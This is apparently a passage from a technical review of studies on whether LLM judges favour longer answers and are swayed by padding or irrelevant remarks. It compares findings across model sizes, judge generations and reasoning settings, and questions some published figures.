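Comparing models of different sizes within a family avoids some of these differences in training. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 500 pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions originally averaged 103 tokens and the incorrect ones 139. They then cut each correct solution to its final answer, about two tokens, and left the incorrect one unchanged. On the edited pairs, the 8-billion-parameter judge picked the correct answer 20.2% of the time, the 70-billion one 56.2% and the 405-billion one 61.9%.

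The gap between 8 and 70 billion parameters is very large, but the gap between 70 and 405 billion could be due to chance. Smaller models from other companies also did worse than those companies' larger ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.8% and GPT-4o 71.6%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 22.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.0%.

How much of this is length bias depends on how well the judges did on the original pairs. We can estimate that from another part of the experiment, in which a second model read each verdict, pointed out possible bias and let the judge reconsider. With this help, the smallest Llama judge was right on 92.0% of the edited pairs, but it was right on both the original and edited versions of only 44.0% of pairs. So it was right on at least 44% of the original pairs and at most 52%. The same calculation for the larger judges gives the table below, which assumes that the second model did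 not change the verdicts on the original pairs.

| Llama 3.1 judge | Right on original pairs (estimate) | Right on edited pairs | Correct verdicts lost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 44 to 52% | 20.2% | 65 to 71% |
| 70 billion | 89 to 95% | 56.2% | 37 to 41% |
| 405 billion | 90 to 97% | 61.9% | 31 to 36% |

If these estimates are right, the smallest judge could barely tell a correct solution from an incorrect one even when both showed their working. After the edit, its accuracy fell by 24 to 32 percentage points, and the largest judge's fell by a similar 28 to 35. But the smallest judge lost about two thirds of its correct verdicts, while the largest lost about one third. The largest judge was therefore clearly more resistant when measured by the share of correct verdicts lost, but not when measured by the drop in percentage points.

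The edit also changed more than the length. A bare number gives the judge no reasoning to check, so the judge has to solve the problem itself, and larger models are better at mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 22.6% on the mathematics problems but 71.2% on a similar length test with factual questions.

Park and colleagues tested judges on a small set of hand-picked pairs in which the worse answer is the longer one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, making 34 judgments. Llama-3-8B got 8 right and Llama-3-70B got 21. Guessing would get about 17 right, so the smaller judge favored the longer answer. Llama-2-70B, an older model the same size as Llama-3-70B, got none right. The researchers chose the pairs partly from cases that had fooled existing judges, including both Llama-3 models, so the absolute scores are lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

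Some comparisons show no benefit from size. On expansion pairs, where both answers have the same content, Soumik found a stronger preference for the longer answer in Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) than in the lighter Flash (+0.24). In the simple model, q is near zero on such pairs, so better perception of quality offers little protection. With only 50 pairs, the two scores are statistically indistinguishable, and the failed expansions in that dataset add further doubt, but nothing suggests that the larger model did better.

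Reward models provide another counterexample. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often such models score a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did so 79.3% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 67.5% when it was verbose. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 84.9% and 71.0%. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but the gap grew slightly, from 11.8 to 13.9 points. Both models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, whereas the judges of 2023 erred in favor of longer answers.

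Training can matter more than size. Park and colleagues' Llama-3-8B judge made 8 correct judgments before training on human preferences and 26 after. When they added training examples in which the worse answer is the more attractive one, it made 29. Both trained versions beat a 70-billion-parameter model without this training, which made 21.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models of the same size. Qwen3-8B lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts to length when simply prompted to judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, lost 12.5%, close to the 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters to resist biases. Larger models lost fewer correct verdicts among those that write out their judgments, while the reward models lost few at any size. These scaling results combine twelve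 kinds of bias, so the trend for length alone could be different.

Good accuracy on unedited answers did not guarantee robustness. Zhou and colleagues single out Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model that performed strongly on the original pairs but lost 38.2% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became the longer one.

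## Do judges released in 2025 and 2026 still favour longer answers?

Several judges from 2024 and 2025 still prefer the longer of two answers even when it adds no information. But five judges from 2026 mark down padded answers, sometimes so much that they choose the worse answer. A large study that covers both periods finds almost no effect of length in any judge, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

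The judges of 2023, the baseline for all of these comparisons, strongly preferred longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of answers that a small model, Vicuna-7B, had written to the same prompt, using three prompts with 100 answers each. When one answer had many more words than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The paper notes that the longer answers may have been better, and the same doubt applies to much of the newer evidence.

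### Almost no correlation in 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* covers 21 judges from nine companies, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Each judged 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper concludes that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models, and recommends that people validating judges stop treating length bias as a main concern under standard pairwise prompts.

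The study's own data do not show a fall. The correlation with length averages 0.006 for the four judges from 2024, 0.003 for the nine from 2025, and 0.003 for the eight from 2026. These differences are far too small to mean anything, because even if length had no effect, 2,391 pairs would typically give a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance.

*Reliability without Validity* included no judge from 2023, so the claim that length bias has fallen depends on a comparison with older papers. Those papers reported that length and style explained 20 to 40% of the variation in verdicts. If length alone explained 20%, its correlation with verdicts would be about 0.45. But the older papers used different answers and methods, so we can't tell whether judges have changed or whether the newer test would also have given a value near zero for GPT-3.5.

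### The same models on expansion pairs

Soumik tested five judges on expansion pairs, in which the longer answer adds words but no new facts, and on truncation pairs, in which the longer answer is more complete. The larger study also tested all five, so their results in the two studies can be compared directly.

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the longer answer on expansion pairs | Chose the complete answer on truncation pairs |
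|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 25 of 25 |

The paper appeared in 2026, but Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the other three judges date from 2025.

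On expansion pairs, the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could be chance unless it called nearly all the other pairs a tie. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all the judges preferred concise answers, but this does not fit the revised scores, three of which are clearly positive.

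According to Soumik, Llama and the two Gemini models favour length whatever the content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o respond more to quality, because they do not reward filler but still prefer a complete answer to a truncated one. The truncation results support only part of this, since a judge that favoured only length would also choose the complete answer. They show that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o do not penalise long answers in general, but they are weak evidence about the other three.

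Whether a judge favours longer answers also depends on the prompt. The scores in the table come from a minimal prompt. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. When the prompt added scoring criteria and each pair was judged in both orders, GPT-4o scored +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.14. All five judges leaned towards the longer answer in that setup, with Llama the highest at +0.56.

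### Why Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.0011 in one study and +0.44 in the other

Part of the gap comes from the data. The two answers in an MT-Bench pair differ in content and often in quality, so a judge usually has a reason other than length to choose one. The answers in an expansion pair have the same content, so a slight preference for length can decide every verdict. Llama should therefore show a weaker preference for length on MT-Bench. Length would still decide some close verdicts, though, and the correlation would be clearly positive unless the longer answers tended to be worse.

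The measures differ too. Soumik's score counts how often a judge picks the longer answer. A Pearson correlation also depends on how much longer that answer is, so a few pairs with extreme differences carry a lot of weight. That can weaken a correlation, but it probably doesn't explain why all 21 judges are below 0.011.

The prompt is another possible cause, and *Reliability without Validity* warns that its result holds for a single pairwise template. But the wording seems to matter little for Llama, which scored +0.44, +0.46 and +0.56 on expansion pairs under three quite different prompts.

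Reasoning also cannot explain the conflicting results for Llama 3.3 70B, because that model has no built-in reasoning. The larger study switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so that all judges worked under similar conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was limited to 128 thinking tokens. The paper makes no claim about how these models judge with reasoning switched on, so its results for Gemini and most of the 2026 models may not hold in that setting.

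#### What human votes would predict

On MT-Bench pairs where people chose a winner, the 21 judges agreed with them in 79 to 85% of cases. If people tended to choose the longer answer, the judges should too, even if no judge has a length bias of its own.

*Reliability without Validity* lists length correlations for the judges but not for the human voters. In other datasets, people often choose the longer answer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the text designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people picked the better text 66.9% of the time. In *PARIKSHA*, LLM judges chose the longer answer in about 60% of cases when the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, and humans did so slightly more often. Mikhailov and colleagues report that people judged the longer of two Hindi answers more relevant in 85.6% of cases.

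The preference for longer answers is not universal. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a set of human preferences in which the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. If the MT-Bench votes were similar, a correlation near zero would be unsurprising.

A rough calculation shows how little room there is. Suppose people chose the longer MT-Bench answer 60% of the time. If we code the longer answer as 1 and the shorter one as −1, and do the same for the choice, the correlation for the human votes is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A judge that agrees with people in 84% of cases, and whose disagreements have nothing to do with length, would pick the longer answer in

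0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 40% = 56.8%

of pairs. Its correlation would be 0.568 − 0.432 = 0.136, about 13 times the largest value in the study. To arrive at 0.0103, people would have to choose the longer answer in only 50.8% of pairs. The calculation ignores how much longer each answer is, so the exact figures would differ, but the conclusion would be much the same. The published values are plausible only if the human votes are almost unrelated to length.

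A judge could also reach zero if a bias against length happened to cancel out the better content of longer answers. That could happen with one judge, but it is very unlikely with 21 at once. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B would need the same offsetting bias as Claude Sonnet 4, and other tests show that these models differ in how they treat length.

#### A possible error in the calculation

The values are also suspiciously close to zero. All 21 are positive and lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103, although chance alone would typically produce about 0.02. The judges saw the same pairs and often made the same choices, so the 21 values are not independent. Still, a mistake in handling the two orders would produce this kind of result.

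Suppose a judge prefers a 300-word answer to a 200-word one in both orders. When the longer answer comes first, the length difference is +100 and the judge picks the first answer, coded as +1. After the swap, the difference should be −100 and the verdict is −1, so both judgments count towards a positive correlation. If the calculation kept the difference at +100 after the swap, the two judgments would cancel out. The correlation would then be close to zero for every judge that picks the same answer in both orders, however strongly it prefers long answers.

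This is speculation. The paper defines the measure as the correlation between the length difference and the verdict, but does not explain how the swapped order enters the calculation. The researchers plan to release every verdict, which would let others check the calculation and add the missing figure for the human votes.

#### The other figure may be too high

Llama's +0.44 has its own problem because Soumik's data include 16 failed expansions, in which the original was longer than the expanded version. Llama seems to have picked the original in all 16.

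If so, Llama chose the longer answer only six more times than the shorter one across the 34 genuine expansions, for a score of +0.18. The same calculation gives +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are estimates, not published scores, and with so few pairs, scores of this size could be due to chance.

Other studies suggest that Llama does have some preference for length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that it favoured longer answers 9.9 percentage points more often than human annotators did. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also lists Llama among the judges that reward an extra clause without content. A moderate preference therefore seems more likely than one as small as 0.0011 or as large as +0.44.

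### Comparing judges with people

Comparing a judge's preferences with people's on the same answers avoids some of these difficulties. If longer answers are better, people should favour them too, so only the judge's additional preference for length counts as bias.

By this measure, Mikhailov and colleagues found the largest bias in GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 percentage points, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured longer answers about 2 points less than people did. The average was 4.7 points across all judges and 6.5 without the three that gave the fewest valid verdicts, so including weak judges makes the bias look smaller.

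The study appeared in November 2026, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B are both from 2024. Its results show that judges from the generation after GPT-4 still preferred longer answers, but not whether the judges of 2026 do.

The same approach works for pointwise judging. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), people and LLM judges scored answers to questions about software projects. LLM scores tended to rise relative to human scores as answers got longer, with a correlation of 0.179, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the disagreement. The effect is weak, but the correlation is 17 times the largest in the study of 21 judges. The LLM judges were stricter than people at every length, by 4.85 points for answers under 100 words, 1.16 points for 100 to 300 words and 3.06 points for longer ones, so the difference did not rise steadily with length.

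Even this kind of comparison cannot prove bias, because a judge may notice useful details in a long answer that a hurried human rater skips. A narrower test uses pairs that people rated as equal. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, used such pairs to test judges that listen to speech. They took text conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous chatbots, and converted them to speech. They then selected the ties in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other.

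All the speech judges preferred the longer answer, and each preference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). They included GPT-4o-Audio, although the text-only GPT-4o was close to neutral on expansion pairs. Judging speech instead of text may change how a model treats length, but the two tests also used different answers. The speech judges compared natural answers, and even when such a pair is voted a tie, the fuller answer may be slightly better.

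The bias had little effect on the overall ranking of chatbots. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking still had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues explain that ties make up only about 20% of the data and that the preference for length did not help any particular chatbot. The bias would distort a benchmark more if one model were consistently wordier than the rest.

### From rewarding padding to punishing it

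Lukassen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of change, because they ran older and newer judges on the same prompts. They used two judges from the original 2024 CALM study that were still available, GPT-3.5 Turbo (which CALM calls ChatGPT) and GPT-4o. They added five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google), and Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba). They gave every judge CALM's instruction to ignore length.

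The table gives each judge's excess in percentage points, with its 95% interval, and its accuracy, the share of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge | Excess, worse answer padded | Excess, better answer padded | Accuracy before padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 (12 to 19) | 7 (4 to 10) | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 2 (0 to 3) | 4 (2 to 6) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
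| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 (1 to 5) | 19 (15 to 22) | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 (0 to 3) | 14 (11 to 17) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 (0 to 3) | 13 (10 to 16) | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 (−1 to 1) | 10 (7 to 13) | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 (−1 to 2) | 17 (14 to 21) | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favours padded answers whether they are better or worse. Its accuracy fell by 14 points when the worse answer was padded and rose by 9 points when the better answer was padded, a gain that came only from this bias.

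All five judges released in 2026 favour shorter answers instead. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points when the better answer was the padded one. All five count as biased under the 5-point threshold, and GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Claude models would pass a 10-point threshold.

CALM's original test, which pads only the worse answer, would have missed this. On that test, the five newer judges have an excess of at most 3 and seem almost unaffected by padding. Their bias against padding even helps them a little. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the worse answer for 6% of the questions before that answer was padded and 2% afterward.

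GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the least affected of the seven by which answer was padded. It lost 2 points of accuracy when the worse answer was padded and 4 when the better one was. Soumik also found it close to neutral with the minimal prompt, using different questions and a different kind of added text. The agreement between two independent tests makes it more credible that GPT-4o had little preference either way, at least under a simple prompt.

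When the researchers padded the better answer, the share of verdicts for it rose by 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fell by 4 with GPT-4o and by 19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Over these generations, OpenAI's models seem to have gone from favouring padding to penalising it. However, this trend rests on only three models, and the test did not include older models from Anthropic, Google or Alibaba, so it can't show whether theirs changed in the same way.

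Among the 2026 judges, greater capability does not bring the effect closer to zero. Qwen3.8-27B has the smallest excess on padded better answers and GPT-6.1 Sol has the largest, and their intervals do not overlap. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol was more accurate than Qwen3.8-27B (76% against 72%) on the unedited preference data in the same study, where the better answer is harder to identify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did somewhat better on padding than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but that difference could be due to chance.

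A model's response to padding can also change with further training. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, had excesses of 2 and 6 on padded better answers, compared with 10 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The decision models also skip the written explanation that the LLM judges give, so training may not be the only cause. Lukassen and colleagues do not try to explain why the newer LLM judges penalise padding, because the companies do not publish their training data.

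#### Why GPT-3.5 looks worse than it did in CALM

In CALM's 2024 results, padding the worse answer produced an excess of about 10 points for ChatGPT and about 2 for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test and found a similar excess for GPT-4o, but 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The order of the answers probably accounts for some of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly favours the answer shown first, and CALM's released data always put the better answer first. When Lukassen and colleagues moved an answer from first to second place, the share of verdicts for it fell by roughly 40 percentage points. This bias would have made padding less likely to sway the judge in CALM, but in the new test the better answer came first in only half of the pairs. The new test also used a lower temperature, and the model served under the same name may have changed since 2024.

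### Is it a mistake to punish padding?

On a strict reading of the prompt, it is, because the instruction is not to let length influence the verdict, and the padded answer is as correct and complete as the original.

In CALM's question about the price of a pen, padding lengthens the better answer from 41 words to 79. The padded version says the magazine is "interestingly enough" half the price of the book, and ends with "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." The padded answer is tedious but easy to follow, and many readers would still choose it over the slangy answer that ends in "dude".

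But padding can also make an answer less clear, which lowers its quality under CALM's own definition. The prompt used to generate the original answers specifies "concise language" for the better one. The judges' list of criteria mentions neither clarity nor conciseness, so they had to decide whether wordiness makes an answer less helpful, and it is reasonable to think it does.

The newer judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same questions. When one 2026 LLM judge stopped preferring the better answer after it was padded, a second judge did the same in 46% of cases, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. GPT-4-Turbo may have damaged some answers more than others, and the judges may have detected the damage. Alternatively, some pairs may already have been closer in quality, so that even a small penalty for padding reversed the verdict.

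GPT-4o's results complicate the first explanation, because it kept 95% of its verdicts on the same padded answers. Either it missed a loss of clarity that the newer models detected, or the newer models are too sensitive to wordiness. The edited pairs have no human verdicts, so we cannot tell which. Some of the changed verdicts are probably reasonable, but it would be surprising if all of them were, since the original answers differed enough for the 2026 judges to be right at least 94% of the time.

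In training, the more important question is whether these judges dislike only filler or long answers in general.

The truncation pairs were designed to tell these two cases apart, and Soumik's judges did well on them. But those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and Lukassen and colleagues did not run a similar test on their 2026 judges. Some evidence from natural answers suggests that LLM judges do not penalise length as such. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical answer twice as long as another to the same question scored on average 0.59 points higher on a marking scheme, and as much as 1.23 points higher in longer conversations. These figures do not separate length from content, but a strong general dislike of long answers would tend to lower them.

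#### Filler and elaboration

The kind of text used to lengthen an answer may matter as much as the judge's age. CALM's padding repeats what the reader already knows, while Soumik's expansions were supposed to add detail, which can look like a fuller explanation.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports an experiment with 15 judges, comparing short statements with the same statements plus a clause that sounds authoritative but has no content. The researchers assigned the clauses independently of quality, so longer statements were no better on average. GPT-4o-mini and judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families rewarded the clause, while the most capable models at the time were close to neutral. Obvious filler counted against an answer.

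For the judges that rewarded the clause, the effect was large enough to distort a ranking. The statements' estimated quality correlated with whether they contained the extra clause (between 0.22 and 0.49), although their real quality was unrelated to it.

This makes it harder to tell when judges switched from rewarding length to penalising it, if they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers in Soumik's 2025 test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised them in the 2026 test by Lukassen and colleagues. Google may have changed how its models treat length, or both models may reward elaboration and penalise repetition. GPT-4o was the only judge in both tests, and it was nearly neutral in each. Running the 2026 judges on expansion pairs with plausible elaboration, and the 2025 judges on CALM's repetitive padding, would distinguish between the two explanations.

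## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge harder to sway?

Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate and less likely to change its verdict in response to padding or an irrelevant remark. It is much less clear whether reasoning weakens the preference for length itself. The main padding experiment that compares the same judges with and without reasoning pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes long answers would also appear robust.

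### How reasoning could help or hurt

Suppose one answer to a mathematics problem is short and correct, while the other is long and contains an arithmetic error. A judge that gives its verdict at once has to rely on its first impression, but a reasoning judge can solve the problem and check each answer against its own solution before comparing them. In the simple model s = kq − bℓ, the judge picks the better answer if s is positive. Here q is how much better that answer is, ℓ is how much longer the worse answer is, k is the judge's ability to detect quality, and b is its preference for length. Checking the answers first raises k. Reasoning might also lower b if the judge works out that the extra sentences only repeat earlier ones. But when both answers have the same content, q is zero, so a higher k doesn't help.

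Reasoning can also make a judge easier to sway. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so an irrelevant detail that enters the reasoning can influence the rest of the argument. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. Two answers both say that Captain Corelli has a passion for music and romance, and the prompt adds that 90% of people prefer answer A. The judge's reasoning starts with the point that both answers contain the same facts. It then treats the majority preference as a sign that it has missed something, rechecks the answers, and concludes that A is better supported, although the dataset lists A as the worse answer. Padding could have a similar effect, since a longer answer gives the judge more text to cite in its favour.

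### The same judge with reasoning on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The two judges in each comparison therefore have the same parameters and prompt, although the settings that control randomness differ slightly. For the bias tests, the researchers used the 4-billion-parameter model and 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

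In the padding test, another model lengthened the rejected answer, using essentially CALM's prompt. Jayarao and colleagues restricted this test to pairs whose answers can be verified, which left two of RewardBench's four tasks. In the distraction test, they added a remark that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same, which they call consistency and which corresponds to CALM's robustness rate.

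| Task | Padding, reasoning off | Padding, reasoning on | Remark, reasoning off | Remark, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | not tested | not tested | 94.70% | 95.37% |
| Chat Hard | 59.45% | 71.89% | 84.10% | 89.07% |
| Safety | not tested | not tested | 93.55% | 94.00% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 88.28% | 95.06% | 84.42% | 96.60% |
| Average | 73.86% | 83.48% | 89.19% | 93.76% |

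About two thirds of the average gain from reasoning in the distraction test came from mathematics and code. On Chat and Safety, reasoning made a difference of less than one point.

Reasoning also improved the judge's accuracy on unedited pairs most in mathematics and code, from 77.06% to 96.08%. When the two answers in these pairs swapped places, the judge changed 24% of its verdicts without reasoning and 4% with it. Many of the verdicts it gave without reasoning were evidently so unstable that almost any change to the prompt could have reversed them.

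When the remark was added, 10.8% of verdicts changed without reasoning and 6.2% changed with it, but some of these might have changed with no edit at all. Jayarao and colleagues did not send the same prompt twice, so we can't calculate how many changes were due to the remark. If sending the same prompt again had changed 8% of verdicts without reasoning and 3% with it, the remark would have added about 3 points in both cases. Reasoning would then have made the judge more consistent but no less distractible.

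The padding result is also ambiguous because only the rejected answer was made longer. Reasoning may have helped the judge ignore the padding or made the judge dislike it. Without reasoning, the judge was right on only 60.09% of unedited Chat Hard pairs, so some of its verdict changes after padding may have corrected mistakes.

The figures are called consistency in the text but accuracy in the results caption, so it's unclear which they measure. If they measure accuracy, padding hurt the reasoning judge more on Chat Hard, though it remained the more accurate of the two. Its score fell from 78.78% to 71.89%, while the score of the judge without reasoning barely changed, from 60.09% to 59.45%. This comparison is rough because the padded pairs are only a subset of the task.

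A very small model may gain little from reasoning. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 44.52% on unedited Chat Hard pairs without reasoning and 46.60% with it, both worse than guessing. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.60% to 60.14% with reasoning.

### Irrelevant remarks and DeepSeek-R1

Wang, Lou and colleagues compared two reasoning judges, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, with three ordinary ones, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 belongs to the same family as DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. R1-70b is Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so the natural comparison is with Llama 3.3.

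The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend", which referred either to the correct answer or to the wrong one. The effect was largest on Emerton-DPO, a set of human preferences on varied tasks:

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy with no remark | Remark about the correct answer | Remark about the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 68% | 56% | 82% |
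| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| R1-70b | Yes | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80% | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | No | 80% | 56% | 89% |

The paper reports an 18% decrease for R1, from 68% to 56%. This is a relative figure, and the absolute drop is 12 percentage points. By the same measure, V3 fell 43%, GPT-4o 30%, Llama 3.3 25% and R1-70b 5%.

Except for R1-70b, the judges tended to avoid whichever answer the remark mentioned. Their accuracy fell when the remark was about the correct answer and rose when it was about the wrong one, so the increase doesn't show better judging.

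In both families, the reasoning judge lost less accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. The same was true on Orca-DPO, where a remark about the correct answer lowered V3's accuracy by 20 points and R1's by 6, and Llama 3.3's by 16 and R1-70b's by 1. But an ordinary judge can be about as hard to distract as a reasoning one. On the three preference sets other than Emerton, GPT-4o lost 1 to 5 points and R1 lost 5 or 6.

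These differences are also noisy because each dataset has only 100 questions. The paper reports GPT-4o's accuracy on unedited Emerton questions four times, once for each kind of bias, and the values range from 66% to 80% even though the task should be the same each time. A gap of a few points between two judges therefore means little.

On factual questions, R1's accuracy never changed by more than 4 points. These were ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, so R1 was choosing an answer rather than comparing two essays. With no irrelevant remark added, R1 also got 97% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 46% for GPT-4o, and a model that can work out the answer should be harder to sway with such a remark.

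Psychology allows a fairer comparison of GPT-4o and R1, since both started at 82% accuracy. When the remark was about the correct option, GPT-4o fell to 71% and R1 stayed at 82%. This suggests that R1's advantage does not come only from knowing more answers. But reasoning did not always keep accuracy stable, as R1-70b's score shifted by up to 9 points in mathematics and 8 in history.

#### A remark that enters the reasoning

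One of R1's mistakes shows how a distraction can come to dominate a judge's reasoning. The question is where a pear was at the beginning of a story, and the prompt adds that answer A will go hiking at the weekend. Both answers correctly say that the pear was in a red suitcase. R1's reasoning first goes over the story and calls the remark about hiking unrelated. It then raises the possibilities that the prompt contains a typo and that the remark means A is correct. R1 finally chooses A, although B is the preferred answer in the dataset.

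R1 correctly identified the distraction in its reasoning but still didn't ignore it. The example is limited evidence of harm, though. The two answers agree on the facts, so the choice was close, and without R1's reasoning on the unedited prompt we can't be sure that the remark changed the verdict.

Text that resembles reasoning can sway these judges too. When Wang, Lou and colleagues put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek judges chose the second one more often. The researchers suspect that the models treat the later answer as a conclusion because their training examples put reasoning first and the answer last. V3 showed a similar pattern, so the weakness isn't limited to judges that reason at length.

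### Do warnings and self-reflection help?

Wang, Lou and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first warned the judge about several biases and told it to stay on topic and filter out irrelevant details. The second asked the judge to check its own reasoning for bias and correct any it found, without naming a particular bias. The third gave five worked examples of unbiased judging, one of which explains why a long passage about the life of the chemist Gilbert Lewis is irrelevant to the simple question about chemical bonds that it accompanies.

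The paper reports its largest gains, of up to 27 percentage points, for claims about what the majority believes. The results for distraction are weaker. The table shows accuracy on Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset about factual accuracy, first when the remark is about the correct answer and then when it is about the wrong one.

| Judge | No addition | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
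|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% / 66% | 66% / 70% | 62% / 66% | 69% / 67% |
| R1-70b | 55% / 59% | 54% / 58% | 60% / 62% | 61% / 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% / 73% | 44% / 74% | 42% / 72% | 59% / 58% |

The gap between the two numbers in a cell measures distraction better than either number alone, because the two conditions differ only in which answer the remark mentions. The warning raised R1's accuracy in both conditions but narrowed the gap only from 6 points to 4. It seems to have made R1 a slightly better judge in general, if it had any effect. With 100 questions, chance could easily explain a change of this size.

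Llama 3.3 had much more room to improve, with a gap of 28 points. The gap was 30 points with either the warning or the request for self-reflection. The worked examples nearly eliminated the gap, but they raised accuracy in one condition and lowered it in the other, so the average stayed at about 59%. They might still help a judge that needs to be fair to two competing models, since a stray remark would no longer favour either side. On chemistry questions, none of the additions changed R1's accuracy by more than 2 points when the remark was about the correct option, but R1 was already right 93% of the time.

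### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments also vary reasoning within a single model, but they measure accuracy or other biases rather than the effect of padding. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy across three judging benchmarks, especially on tasks that themselves require reasoning. This agrees with the results of Jayarao and colleagues on unedited pairs.

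For some strong judges, extra reasoning makes no measurable difference. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs twice, using about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof the first time and about 10,400 the second. Both times, it agreed with the reference grades on whether a proof should pass in 84.0% of cases, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten decisions changed, with as many corrections as new errors. But for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest.

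The closest test of distraction comes from a study of moral judgments. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) measures how much a model's verdicts vary when the demographic details of a case change. Turning reasoning on reduced this inconsistency in three of five leading models and increased it in none. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per verdict for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the results can't show which model would benefit most from the same amount of reasoning.

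Comparing a model's longer and shorter reasoning on the same task can mislead, because the model may reason for longer in the cases where it is already less biased. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values distort its answers, found that for most models, answers with longer reasoning were less biased. After further analysis, the researchers concluded that this link is not evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias. Comparing effort levels set in advance avoids this problem, and in two of the paper's tasks, higher effort did reduce bias.

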